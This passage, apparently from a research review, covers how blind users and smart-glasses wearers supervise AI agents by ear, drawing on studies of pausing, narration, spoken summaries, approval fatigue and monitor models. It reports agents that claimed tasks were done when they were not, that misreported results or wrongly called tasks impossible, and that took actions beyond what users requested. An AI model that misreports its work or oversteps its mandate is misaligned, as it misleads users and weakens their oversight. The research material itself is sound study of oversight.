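| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Time | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
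| Awareness of the agent's actions (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Awareness of the results (out of 7) | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Morae took longer mainly because people were making choices. But the other agents failed more often, and failed tasks take time too. If the times in the table are averages per task, participants spent about 190 seconds per completed task with TaxyAI, 200 with Operator and 210 with Morae. By this measure, the pauses added very little time.

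The awareness scores are participants' own ratings, so they don't measure how many errors people would have caught. The same is true of the scores from the automated rides for people with visual impairments. In the field study, people who had missed a choice usually didn't realize they had.

The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the pauses, because Morae added sounds and confirmations too. Another disadvantage for Operator was that it worked in a browser on a remote computer and sent users pictures of it, which a screen reader couldn't read, so participants couldn't easily check the results themselves. One said that with Operator she often felt unsure whether her changes had taken effect.

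### When "done" is wrong

Blind users have particular trouble checking a visual result. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, Operator made a slide's background light blue but reported that it had made it purple. Pausing would not have prevented this, because the user had already chosen the colour. A running commentary would not have prevented it either if the agent mistook blue for purple. The user would need another person or an independent program to check the colour.

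Many agents also stop just before the end. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use a desktop agent for three weeks in 12 programs, including Word and Excel. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and partly completed another 34%. In the partly completed tasks, it did an average of 68% of the necessary steps before something went wrong.

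When asked to save a document as a PDF, the agent opened the right menu and selected PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button. When a user wanted text in 14-point Arial, it sometimes changed the font but not the size. Someone listening to its steps would have heard several correct ones and might well have assumed it had completed the rest.

An agent can also mislead users by wrongly reporting that a task is impossible. When one user asked for custom margins in Word, the agent couldn't find the setting and said there was no such option. A user who believes this may never look for the setting again.

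The success rate covers only the tasks people were willing to give the agent. Some participants avoided using it for banking and personal documents, and some stopped giving it certain kinds of work after it failed repeatedly. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may finish more of these tasks.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues likewise found that agents often left out the last click on "Save" or "Apply". The blind participants in their study listened for confirmations such as "Saved" or "Added to cart" before they considered a task finished. After an agent's task, software could read out the website's own confirmation, or say "The website hasn't confirmed this" if there was none. The website's confirmation would be better evidence than the agent's own report, although some websites show one before the change has taken effect.

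### Agents that explain each step

Patapati's *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* introduces NeXUI, a test of agents that must explain everything they do to a blind or low-vision user. It contains 225 tasks, such as changing settings and correcting form errors. At each step, the agent chooses an action and explains what it is doing and how this helps with the task. It must not say that something has changed until the page shows the change.

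In 43 of the tasks, the agent has to stop and ask for approval. For instance, it succeeds if it fills in the details of a payment and stops before pressing the final button.

Patapati tried three of Google's smaller models on 25 of the tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44% | 0.74 |

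The top two models were only one task apart. They received text descriptions of the pages without screenshots, and the test accepts only one route through each task, so a sensible alternative counts as a failure. Larger models that also receive screenshots might do considerably better.

The explanation score measures, among other things, whether the explanation matches the action, refers to the current page and mentions the user's goal. An agent can therefore score well for clearly explaining a wrong step. Software did the scoring, and no blind listeners took part, so it is unclear whether the explanations would help anyone notice a mistake.

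### Pausing at choices or narrating every action

In the field study, tasks that the agent reported as complete took an average of 4.5 steps. If the agent described each step in eight words, such as "Sorting the results by price, lowest price first", the narration would last about 14 seconds at 150 words a minute. The Claude agent clicked 18 times per task, and narrating those clicks at the same rate would take nearly a minute, without counting its typing.

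An agent can talk while it works, so narration doesn't have to make the task much longer. But the user has to keep listening and can't easily use a screen reader for something else meanwhile. If the agent instead pauses to ask questions, the user can ignore it until it asks one, but the work stops until they answer. In the ten-person study, people took about 43 seconds longer with Morae than with Operator.

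The two approaches also expose different errors:

| What goes wrong | Pausing at choices | Narrating every action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks one of several equally cheap products | Exposes it if the agent notices the tie | Names the product but not the alternatives |
| It keeps a default travel date | Exposes it if the agent notices that the user gave no date | Exposes it only if the agent mentions fields it leaves unchanged |
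| It forgets to sort by price | Does not expose it | Lets an attentive listener notice the missing step |
| It never presses "Save" | Does not expose it | Lets an attentive listener notice the missing step |
| It misreads the result | Does not expose it | Does not expose it |

Morae recognized about 70% of the points where it should have paused. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 127 of the 182 field-study tasks with missing details or several suitable options. Its pauses would not have exposed the 113 plain failures. Narration could expose some of those, but only to a listener who noticed that something was missing. A missing "Save" announcement is probably as easy to overlook as a machine that fell silent in the ARKola factory.

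An agent can play a short sound for each routine action, as Morae does, and speak only when there is a choice to make or a result to report. The full list of steps should remain available for users who want to check it.

When the agent offers options, it should keep the list short. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who were blind or had severe low vision shopped with Operator by voice. They could manage about three products at a time, in line with the usual limits of working memory, and wanted the name, price and rating first. They also repeatedly asked for a double-check before anything went into the cart.

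People differ in how often they want an agent to consult them. One participant in the Morae study was happy to let the agent proceed but thought others would want more pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest a threshold for pausing that adapts to the user and the risk, so that the agent would pause more readily at a payment form than when scrolling. A participant in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

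Others wanted to keep control and asked for an agent that would tell them where they were on the screen, what they could do and which step came next. AskEase, the system in *From Struggle to Success* (2026), guides screen-reader users through a task in this way while they press the keys themselves. Patapati notes that in AskEase's evaluation, people completed more tasks with less effort. This approach doesn't suit someone who wants to hand over the whole job, but the user hears the screen reader's response to each action.

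In the flight example, suppose two Friday flights cost the same. An agent that narrates would say, "Selecting the 9:10", and the user would not learn about the other flight. An agent like Morae would ask, "There's one at 9:10 and one at 3:30 for the same price. Which would you like?"

If only one suitable hotel room is available, the agent has no tie to report and may book the room without pausing. It therefore also needs a fixed rule, like the one in NeXUI, to stop before every payment.

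## Agents on smart glasses without a display

People wearing smart glasses without a display have to supervise an agent by ear, but they usually carry a phone that can show a price or a draft e-mail when speech isn't enough. Many of them, however, wear the glasses so they don't have to take out the phone. An agent needs closer supervision than an assistant that only answers questions. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026), a survey of smart glasses, points out that a user can retry after a wrong answer, while an unauthorized purchase can affect them long afterwards.

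### How VisionClaw works

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VisionClaw*, connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to two AI systems. Gemini Live, Google's voice service, talks to the user. OpenClaw, the agent software that deleted e-mails in the Gmail incident, does the work. For example, a user can hold up a product and ask VisionClaw to check its price and reviews and, if they look good, add it to an Amazon cart:

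| Stage | What happens | What the user hears |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and microphone | A phone app sends Gemini the sound and about one picture a second | Nothing |
| Fast speech model | Gemini identifies the product and passes the task to OpenClaw | At most a short phrase such as "Sure, adding that now" |
| Slower agent | OpenClaw opens a browser, finds the product, reads the reviews and adds it to the cart | Nothing |
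| Report | Gemini turns OpenClaw's result into speech | A confirmation |

The user therefore doesn't hear how the agent decided that the reviews were good enough, or whether it had to choose between several similar products. Liu and colleagues list the lack of frequent audio feedback as a limitation of the system, and suggest that integrating the two models more closely would allow more updates.

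Gemini has only one tool, which sends OpenClaw a text description of the task. If Gemini mistakes one book for another, OpenClaw will look for the wrong book. Gemini could read the description aloud before OpenClaw starts, which would take a few seconds and let the user catch the mistake while still holding the book.

### Twelve people, four tasks

In a laboratory study, 12 people each did four tasks in three ways. With VisionClaw, they looked at an object and said what they wanted. With OpenClaw on a phone, they typed or dictated the request and had to describe the object, because the agent couldn't see it. With the glasses and Gemini Live alone, they could ask about the object but had to do the task themselves on a phone.

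| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note of what is on a receipt | 102 s, 58% successful | 128 s, 100% | 149 s, 100% |
| Draft an e-mail to a paper's first author | 106 s, 83% | 131 s, 67% | 216 s, 100% |
| Look up a book and add it to a cart if its rating is above 4.5 | 93 s, 100% | 101 s, 92% | 89 s, 92% |
| Control a smart light | 41 s, 100% | 32 s, 100% | 86 s, 100% |
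| All four | 342 s, 85.4% | 392 s, 89.6% | 541 s, 97.9% |

Overall, VisionClaw was 13% faster than the agent on a phone and 37% faster than the glasses without an agent. But the difference in time between VisionClaw and the phone agent wasn't statistically significant on any single task. Most of the time savings seem to come from having an agent. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of having no screen, because the phone agent had a screen but no camera.

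The differences in success rates were not significant either, though 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference. Five people failed the receipt task with VisionClaw, and none failed it with the other two systems. With only five people differing, even that split falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to difficulty capturing small print. Without the receipt task, VisionClaw's success rate would be 94%, compared with 86% for the phone agent and 97% for the glasses alone.

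If an agent saves a note about a receipt and says only "I've saved the note", the user can't tell whether the total is right. The agent could instead say the shop's name and the total, which the user could compare with the receipt in their hand.

After using each system, participants rated their workload and their experience:

| Average rating | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone | Glasses without an agent |
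|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (0–20) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Frustration (0–20) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Confidence that the system had done the task correctly (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

The first three ratings differed significantly across the three systems. In pairwise comparisons, people were significantly less frustrated with VisionClaw than with the glasses alone, but no rating differed significantly between VisionClaw and the phone agent.

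People were about equally confident in all three systems, even though seven of the 48 tasks failed with VisionClaw and one failed with the glasses alone. They rated each system once for all four tasks, so the ratings don't show how many people noticed a wrong note. One participant said, "you will always have to double check".

### Four researchers use it every day

Four members of the research team then used VisionClaw in daily life in February and March 2026. They made 555 requests in almost 26 hours of use, over an average of 14 days each. Looking up information made up 30% of the requests, shopping 19% and communication 14%.

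The median wait for a response was 12.2 seconds, long enough for an agent to say about 30 words. When the agent used a browser, the median was 15.5 seconds, and even replies that needed no tools took 8.4 seconds. Each command led to an average of 3.2 tool executions, such as running a program or opening a web page. At least four tool executions followed 29% of commands, and one command led to 27.

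The researchers found this way of working calmer than using a phone. They gave commands while brushing their teeth, cooking or walking, and carried on while the agent worked. Waiting felt less stressful to them than watching a loading symbol on a screen.

Users also had less information about what the agent was doing. In one case, a researcher asked about a printed paper without realizing that it had moved out of the camera's view. VisionClaw used an earlier picture and carried out the request correctly. But if the earlier picture had shown a different paper, the researcher would have had no immediate way to know. Users were often unsure whether the system could do what they asked, and one described it as a "lottery".

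### Still working or silently failed

The researchers had difficulty telling whether a task was still running or had failed silently, for instance because of a lost connection. Waiting doesn't quickly show which has happened. About 2% of their requests got no response. If all of these were failures and the other requests took a median of 12.2 seconds, then after 12.2 seconds, 49 of every 100 requests would still be running and two would never get a response. The chance that a request still unanswered at that point had failed would be only about 4%.

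If 95% of the answers arrived within a minute, which is a guess, a minute of silence would raise the chance of a failure to 29%, so the task would still more likely be running than have failed. A user who gives up and repeats the request may end up with two orders.

Distinct sounds for progress and failure would help. The user could also ask, "Are you still working on it?" To answer reliably, the speech model would have to check the task's state. If it relies only on a record that it passed the task to the agent, it may answer yes after the agent has crashed.

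These measures would not catch an agent that wrongly reports success. Liu and colleagues found that users were comfortable delegating minor tasks but didn't trust the system to make purchases or email important contacts unless they could check on a screen. Participants in both studies wanted more feedback so they could review, interrupt or edit the agent's work.

The team proposes keeping a phone synchronized with the glasses, so a user can start a task by voice and check it on the phone. They acknowledge that this would make people depend on a screen again. In the longer term, they favour small visual cues in glasses with a display, because constant spoken updates would demand too much attention.

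### How far to trust the researchers' own experience

The four long-term users co-wrote the paper, so they had reason to like the system. Their report that it felt calmer is weak evidence, especially as they didn't measure stress during those weeks. Their complaints are more convincing because they count against the system. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks failed silently or how often users went back to a screen, so we don't know how common either problem was.

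The researchers also understood how VisionClaw worked. When it went quiet, they could guess that the phone had lost its connection to OpenClaw, while most people wouldn't know what to check. Liu and colleagues note that this knowledge probably affected how they used the system and how much failure they tolerated. Other users might give up sooner or trust the system when they shouldn't.

The speech model was a 2025 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer speech models respond much faster. Google's Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, compared with 1.44 seconds for its predecessor, according to *Google speeds up Gemini AI ahead of smart glasses launch* (Rojas, 2026). This makes conversation smoother, but a fast "I'm on it" doesn't help the user if the slower agent then fails without reporting it.

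### Glasses on sale by December 2026

Glasses without a display are already common. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) lists 12 representative models. Six have no display, including the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which came out in 2023, and those from Xiaomi and Huawei. All 12 have speakers and touch controls.

Google's first glasses of this kind, called Intelligent Eyewear, go on sale on 10 December 2026, starting at $395. *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses* (Brown, 2026) reports that a version with a display will not ship this year. The user starts Gemini by pressing and holding the right arm of the frame or saying "Hey Gemini", and stops it by tapping, holding and swiping backward. Brown lists the gestures without specifying whether the swipe also ends a task running in the background. Some software distinguishes "stop talking" from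 "cancel that", and a user who wants to prevent a payment needs to know which of these the swipe does.

VisionClaw normally sends pictures continuously, but Gemini uses the camera in Google's glasses only when the user asks it to. When Brown held up an object and asked what it was, Gemini couldn't tell him. A Google representative said he had to tell Gemini to look. Requiring this request protects privacy and lets the user know when the agent is relying on a picture.

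The glasses can also start tasks on the phone. In an example from Izadi's *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (2026), Gemini prepares a coffee order in the delivery app DoorDash while the phone stays in the user's pocket, and the user only has to confirm it. Confirming took a tap in Google's demonstration, according to Popular Science's *Google’s Android XR smart glasses hope to succeed* (2026).

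Since August 2026, Gemini Live has also been able to pass spoken requests to Spark, an agent that can work for days or weeks, even when the user isn't using the app (Google, *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*). Thurrott (2026) reports that online payments and other sensitive actions always need a person's approval. Spark requires one of Google's more expensive subscriptions, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (2026).

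### What Gemini may do without asking

The most detailed rules appear in Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a help page on how Gemini operates other apps on a phone. In mid-2026, this feature worked only on certain Pixel and Samsung phones in the United States and South Korea. Google divides actions roughly as follows:

| Action | What the user has to do |
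|---|---|
| Put items in a shopping cart | Nothing, though Gemini may first ask the user to approve its plan |
| Send a message, for example to a driver | Review and confirm it |
| Change details such as a delivery address | Review and confirm the change |
| Enter a password or payment details, sign in or create an account | Take control and do it on the phone |
| Complete a transaction | Take control and do it on the phone |

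These rules apply however confident Gemini is, and they include a fixed stop before every payment.

Google does not guarantee these protections. It says that Gemini "may" ask the user to take control and "aims" to ask for confirmation. It warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission or report a task as done when it isn't. It also says that users are responsible for Gemini's actions, including its mistakes, and that their most important protection is monitoring tasks.

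Someone whose phone is in their pocket can't easily follow that advice. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes a button for watching Gemini's actions live and a notification that the user can't dismiss while Gemini is operating an app. Both are on the phone's screen. To stop a task, the user taps a button in the chat or the notification. So the user can start a task without a screen but needs one to supervise it with the controls these documents describe.

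Other Google agents work similarly. With Gemini Agent, which carries out tasks in a web browser, the user reviews each proposed task and taps "Confirm" or "Decline", or confirms or declines all of them at once, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. A screen makes checking easier, but a hurried user could still confirm everything without reading it. If the five rows of the flight plan appeared in such a list, that user could approve the hotel night along with the new seat.

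### Handing the decision over to a phone

A tap on a phone has two advantages over a spoken yes. The user can see the price, items and address together before approving, and a remark in a conversation can't count as approval, as it did when the Echo in Portland interpreted one as "right".

However, the user must notice that the agent is waiting. In February 2026, Google showed a notification headed "Finish up your task", with a message that Gemini had prepared an order and a button to open DoorDash. If the user doesn't see the notification, the coffee doesn't arrive, and Google warns that the items may remain in the cart. To the user, this is another silent failure, even though the software has worked as intended.

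The agent can tell the user aloud what is left to do, for example, "I haven't ordered yet. Please confirm on your phone." If the user does nothing, the agent should remind them by voice before a price or reservation expires.

The agent should also choose a suitable moment to ask the user to read something. Someone carrying shopping can listen to a sentence but can't read a checkout page, and reading one while crossing a road is unsafe. Unless a deadline is close, the agent can keep the draft for the user to open later. Liu and colleagues found that users returned to unfinished tasks, for instance by asking what had happened to an earlier plan for a trip to Barcelona.

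### Vibration and watches

The agent could also use vibration or a smartwatch instead of speaking or sending the user to a phone. A vibration doesn't interrupt a conversation the way a voice does, and a watch can show a few words. In principle, a watch could display "Hotel, $160, non-refundable" with buttons to accept or refuse, so the user wouldn't have to remember the price or take out a phone.

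There is little evidence on how well showing an agent's intended actions on a phone or watch helps people approve them. Digital Trends reports that when Gemini edits a photo taken with Google's glasses, the user gets a preview on a phone or companion smartwatch. The preview shows a finished result, and an unwanted photo does little harm. People would need more information to approve a payment, and a small screen makes it tempting to leave some out. A watch that displayed only "Confirm booking?" would be no better than a vague spoken question.

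The user may also mistake the agent's vibration for a message, call or alarm, because a phone or watch already vibrates for these. A few words after the vibration, as with the beeps for drivers, would make its meaning clearer.

### Changing the flight through glasses

Suppose the user is walking to work and tells the glasses, "Move my Thursday flight to Friday." As it would for a driver, the agent can look for a Friday seat and hold one if the airline allows.

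The agent then needs approval for the payments. Instead of reading them out, it could take about ten seconds to say, "The Friday flight is ready to check on your phone. I haven't booked it or cancelled Thursday. The seat is held until six."

On the phone, the agent should show the flight and the hotel as separate decisions, with no button to approve both at once. It should leave the meetings and e-mails until the airline has confirmed the new booking. If the user hasn't responded by half past five, the agent can say, "Your Friday seat expires in 30 minutes, and I still need your approval." If the hold runs out, the agent should say so and add that the Thursday flight is unchanged.

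## Spoken summaries of long agent runs

An agent that has worked for an hour may have taken hundreds of steps, but a user who is walking or driving will listen to perhaps ten seconds of summary. The agent can send the full record to the user's phone, but the user may decide before looking at it, and can then object only to what the agent chose to mention.

### Writing for the ear

Radio journalists have long written for people who can't reread. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) collects their rules of thumb. Each sentence should have one idea, a subject near the beginning, and few names and numbers. Radio writers also avoid tongue twisters, unusual word order and hyphenated adjectives such as "mineral-rich".

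An agent should also put the main point first, because the user may interrupt or stop listening. Suppose its written report is "Rebooking complete (fare difference: $40; change fee: $75)". A listener can't hear the brackets and has to add up the figures. "Your flight's now on Friday. The change cost a hundred and fifteen dollars" is easier to follow, and the agent can explain the two charges if the user asks.

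Cho and colleagues tested whether such rules matter for AI assistants by having GPT-4 answer 80 questions. People who heard the answers rated them about as helpful and correct as people who read them. But the listeners gave lower ratings for length (1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.70) and for the amount of information (1.59, compared with 1.72). About nine in ten of the low scores on these two measures came from answers that were too long or contained too much information.

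The team then collected 20,000 pairs of spoken answers, had listeners choose the better one in each pair, and trained two small language models on the choices. They also instructed the models to avoid lists and brackets, and to give at most three to five steps before asking whether to continue. When the models had both the training and the instructions, listeners preferred their answers to the original models' answers, or considered the two equal, in 76% of comparisons. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies similar training to a Japanese model that takes in speech, so that it gives concise, conversational answers instead of long ones full of symbols.

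Listeners' preferences are a risky guide for an agent's reports. Cho's listeners heard answers to general questions, such as how to start running. Someone choosing between two reports of a booking might also prefer the shorter one, even if it left out a fee.

### Twenty-five words for the flight change

A word budget makes the agent's choice explicit. The method below is an illustration and has no test with listeners behind it. Suppose the agent has ten seconds to ask about the flight change, which is 25 words at 150 words a minute. For each item, it estimates three things:

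- *p*, the chance that the user would object to it
- *L*, the loss if the user would have objected but didn't hear about it
- *w*, the number of words it takes to mention

It then ranks the items by *pL*/*w*, the expected loss that each spoken word could prevent. The losses in the table include the user's trouble, converted to dollars:

| Item | *p* | *L* | *pL* | *w* | *pL*/*w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
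| The flight leaves at 9:10 | 10% | $115 | $11.50 | 3 | $3.83 |
| The hotel costs $160 and is non-refundable | 15% | $160 | $24.00 | 10 | $2.40 |
| The flight change costs $115 | 10% | $115 | $11.50 | 8 | $1.44 |
| Two meetings will move | 20% | $20 | $4.00 | 5 | $0.80 |
| Four people will get an e-mail | 10% | $30 | $3.00 | 4 | $0.75 |

The departure time comes first because it takes only three words and a user who can't make the flight would have to pay for another change. A closing question takes four words, which leaves 21, exactly enough for the top three items:

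"The Friday flight at nine ten costs a hundred and fifteen dollars more. A hotel night costs a hundred and sixty dollars and is non-refundable. Do you want just the flight, or both?"

By these estimates, the message covers $47 of the $54 in expected losses. But it drops:

- the two meetings and the four e-mails
- the division of the $115 into a fee and a fare difference
- the other Friday flight at the same price
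- the name and location of the hotel
- the agent's assumption that the user has nowhere to stay
- whether the agent will cancel the Thursday seat before or after it has the Friday one

The agent should therefore treat "both" as approval for the flight and the hotel only, and ask about the meetings and e-mails later.

The message also breaks a radio rule, since "non-refundable" is a hyphenated adjective. Replacing it with "and you can't get it back" would add five words, so something else would have to be cut.

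Ranking by value per word is a standard shortcut for the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a limit. It doesn't always find the best selection, because a long item may not fit in the words that remain. Some items also need to be included regardless of rank, such as any payment the user is about to approve and any fact the law requires.

The bigger weakness is that the agent has to guess *p* and *L*. If moving a meeting has a 5% chance of losing the user a $2,000 contract, the expected loss from that alone is $100, or $20 for each of the five words. The meetings would then come first, but only if the agent knows the client matters.

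If an agent estimates *p* from the user's past approvals, the estimate could be too low. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. If the agent takes such clicks as evidence that the user doesn't mind, it will stop mentioning things the user would have objected to.

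### When different plans sound the same

Suppose the agent could either buy the Friday seat before cancelling the Thursday one, or cancel first, which could leave the user without a flight. The 25-word message is the same for both plans.

If *m*(A) is the message for plan A and *m*(B) the message for plan B, and the user has no other information, then:

*m*(A) = *m*(B) implies P(yes | A) = P(yes | B)

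The user is therefore equally likely to approve the dangerous plan and the safe one, however carefully they listen, because nothing they hear distinguishes the two.

Any short summary fits more than one possible plan. If a plan has ten details and each could go one of two ways, there are 1,024 possible plans. A message that covers three of the details has eight versions, so each version fits 128 plans. A good summary fits only plans that the user would judge alike.

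A listener can ask about what they hear. If they hear "non-refundable", they may ask for a room they can cancel, but nothing in the message prompts them to ask when the agent will cancel the Thursday seat. Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" may bring out an omission, if the listener thinks to ask and the agent recognizes what matters.

Silence can also be informative, but only if software enforces a fixed rule for what the agent reports, such as announcing every payment.

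An agent usually writes the summary of its own work, so a mistake in the work can carry over into the summary. In one test, an agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The user believed the log, but the cart contained only two. An otherwise accurate summary can also omit a choice because the agent didn't recognize that it was making one.

### Can another model find what the agent left out?

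The cart comparison shows one kind of error, but many omissions are harder to define. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models acting as monitors could find important choices that an agent had not raised with its user. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software-engineering cases:

| Set | How the team made the cases | What the monitor has to find |
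|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Removed requirements from a task description but kept the finished code | Important behaviour that the description doesn't cover |
| SilentSwap | Changed five behaviours in the code in ways the existing tests didn't detect | Differences between the code and the description |
| FeedbackTrace | Took real sessions in which a user objected, and cut the record before the objection | The choice that the user went on to question |

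FeedbackTrace comes closest to summarizing an agent's run for a user. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deleted saved data that the user had wanted to keep. Two other models scored how well each of eight monitors' findings matched the choice behind the user's objection, and the monitors' average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1. The monitors cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases.

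Longer records made this harder. For three of the monitors, the average share of cases with relevant evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of the records to 42% in the longest. Users most need summaries of long runs, where these monitors were most likely to miss something.

Sun and colleagues also developed software that groups each request with the agent's actions and response before the monitor reads the record. This generally helped. In a separate test, three monitors had to decide whether a session contained anything worth reporting to the user. The test used 50 sessions that did and 50 that didn't:

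| Monitor | Correct alerts, original record | False alarms, original record | Correct alerts, organized record | False alarms, organized record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its alerts carried little information. GLM-5.3 with organized records was the most selective. But if only ten of 100 runs contained a choice worth reporting, it would flag about five of them and about 14 of the other 90, so nearly three-quarters of its alerts would be unnecessary.

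Monitors can do better when they check for specific problems. The team added prompts to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that made it review its own work at set points, and tested this on five research tasks. One task asked for the best-performing classifier without specifying whether "best" meant overall accuracy or finding every positive case. Codex chose accuracy without asking, which raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut the share of positive cases found from 100% to 33%. With the review, it asked the user, who also chose accuracy. In all five tasks, Codex raised the key issue only with the review. Each comparison was a single run, so the results demonstrate the method but don't measure its reliability.

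### People checking agent records on a screen

People also miss errors when they can see the whole record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots. The shopping cart with a missing item comes from the first study.

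In another task in that study, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

The second study compared ways to summarize a finished task. People recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. A spoken list of sensible steps could reassure a listener in the same way. It is probably better to state an assumption instead, such as "I've assumed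 you need a hotel."

For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
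| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

With a browser and nearly four minutes per answer, people found errors faster using the new display, but they accepted just as many wrong answers and were more confident when they did.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

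Most participants had done some checking, but often of the wrong thing. For example, one defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those they didn't realize what the evidence meant.

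A listener who hears "Your flight is booked" might ask, "Is everything confirmed?" and get a truthful yes about the flight. They would have to ask about meetings to discover that the agent has also moved a client meeting.

A visible failure seemed to make Dissanayake's participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

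### Saying yes out of habit

People may also pay less attention to what they approve as an agent's requests become routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of this problem, called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

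According to Hyrax, a developer blog, Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands, and they caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). Their rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89%, and its rate didn't fall. Fatigue can explain only part of the human result, since people missed more than four in five even at the start. Anthropic used the comparison to support a change that lets software make more of these decisions, so it had an interest in the outcome.

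Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that a voice agent should describe the whole flight change once instead of asking for approval at each of its nine actions, although plans may simply give people more to disagree with.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, from 400 people over 207 days in 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. Among those with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 28% in the earliest tenth to 43% in the latest. Their written comments became no less varied or specific. Higher approval isn't necessarily worse oversight, because the agents may have improved over those months, or reviewers may have learned which code was sound.

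People don't automatically become more careful when an agent asks them for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

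The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan can't attribute the result to any one feature. But the study shows that a prompt protects people only if they can tell which requests to refuse.

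*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for signs of declining attention, such as people spending less time on reviews but approving just as often. A voice agent could check whether the user says yes before it has finished giving the price. If so, it could ask a question that "yes" doesn't answer, such as "Flight only, or both?"

### Taking amounts and recipients from the tool call

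The software that runs an agent can make its summaries more reliable by copying the important facts directly from the tool call. If the agent is about to pay a hotel $160, the software can insert the amount and the recipient into a fixed sentence, so the model can't round the price, call it "a small charge" or leave it out.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help. They had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

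| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
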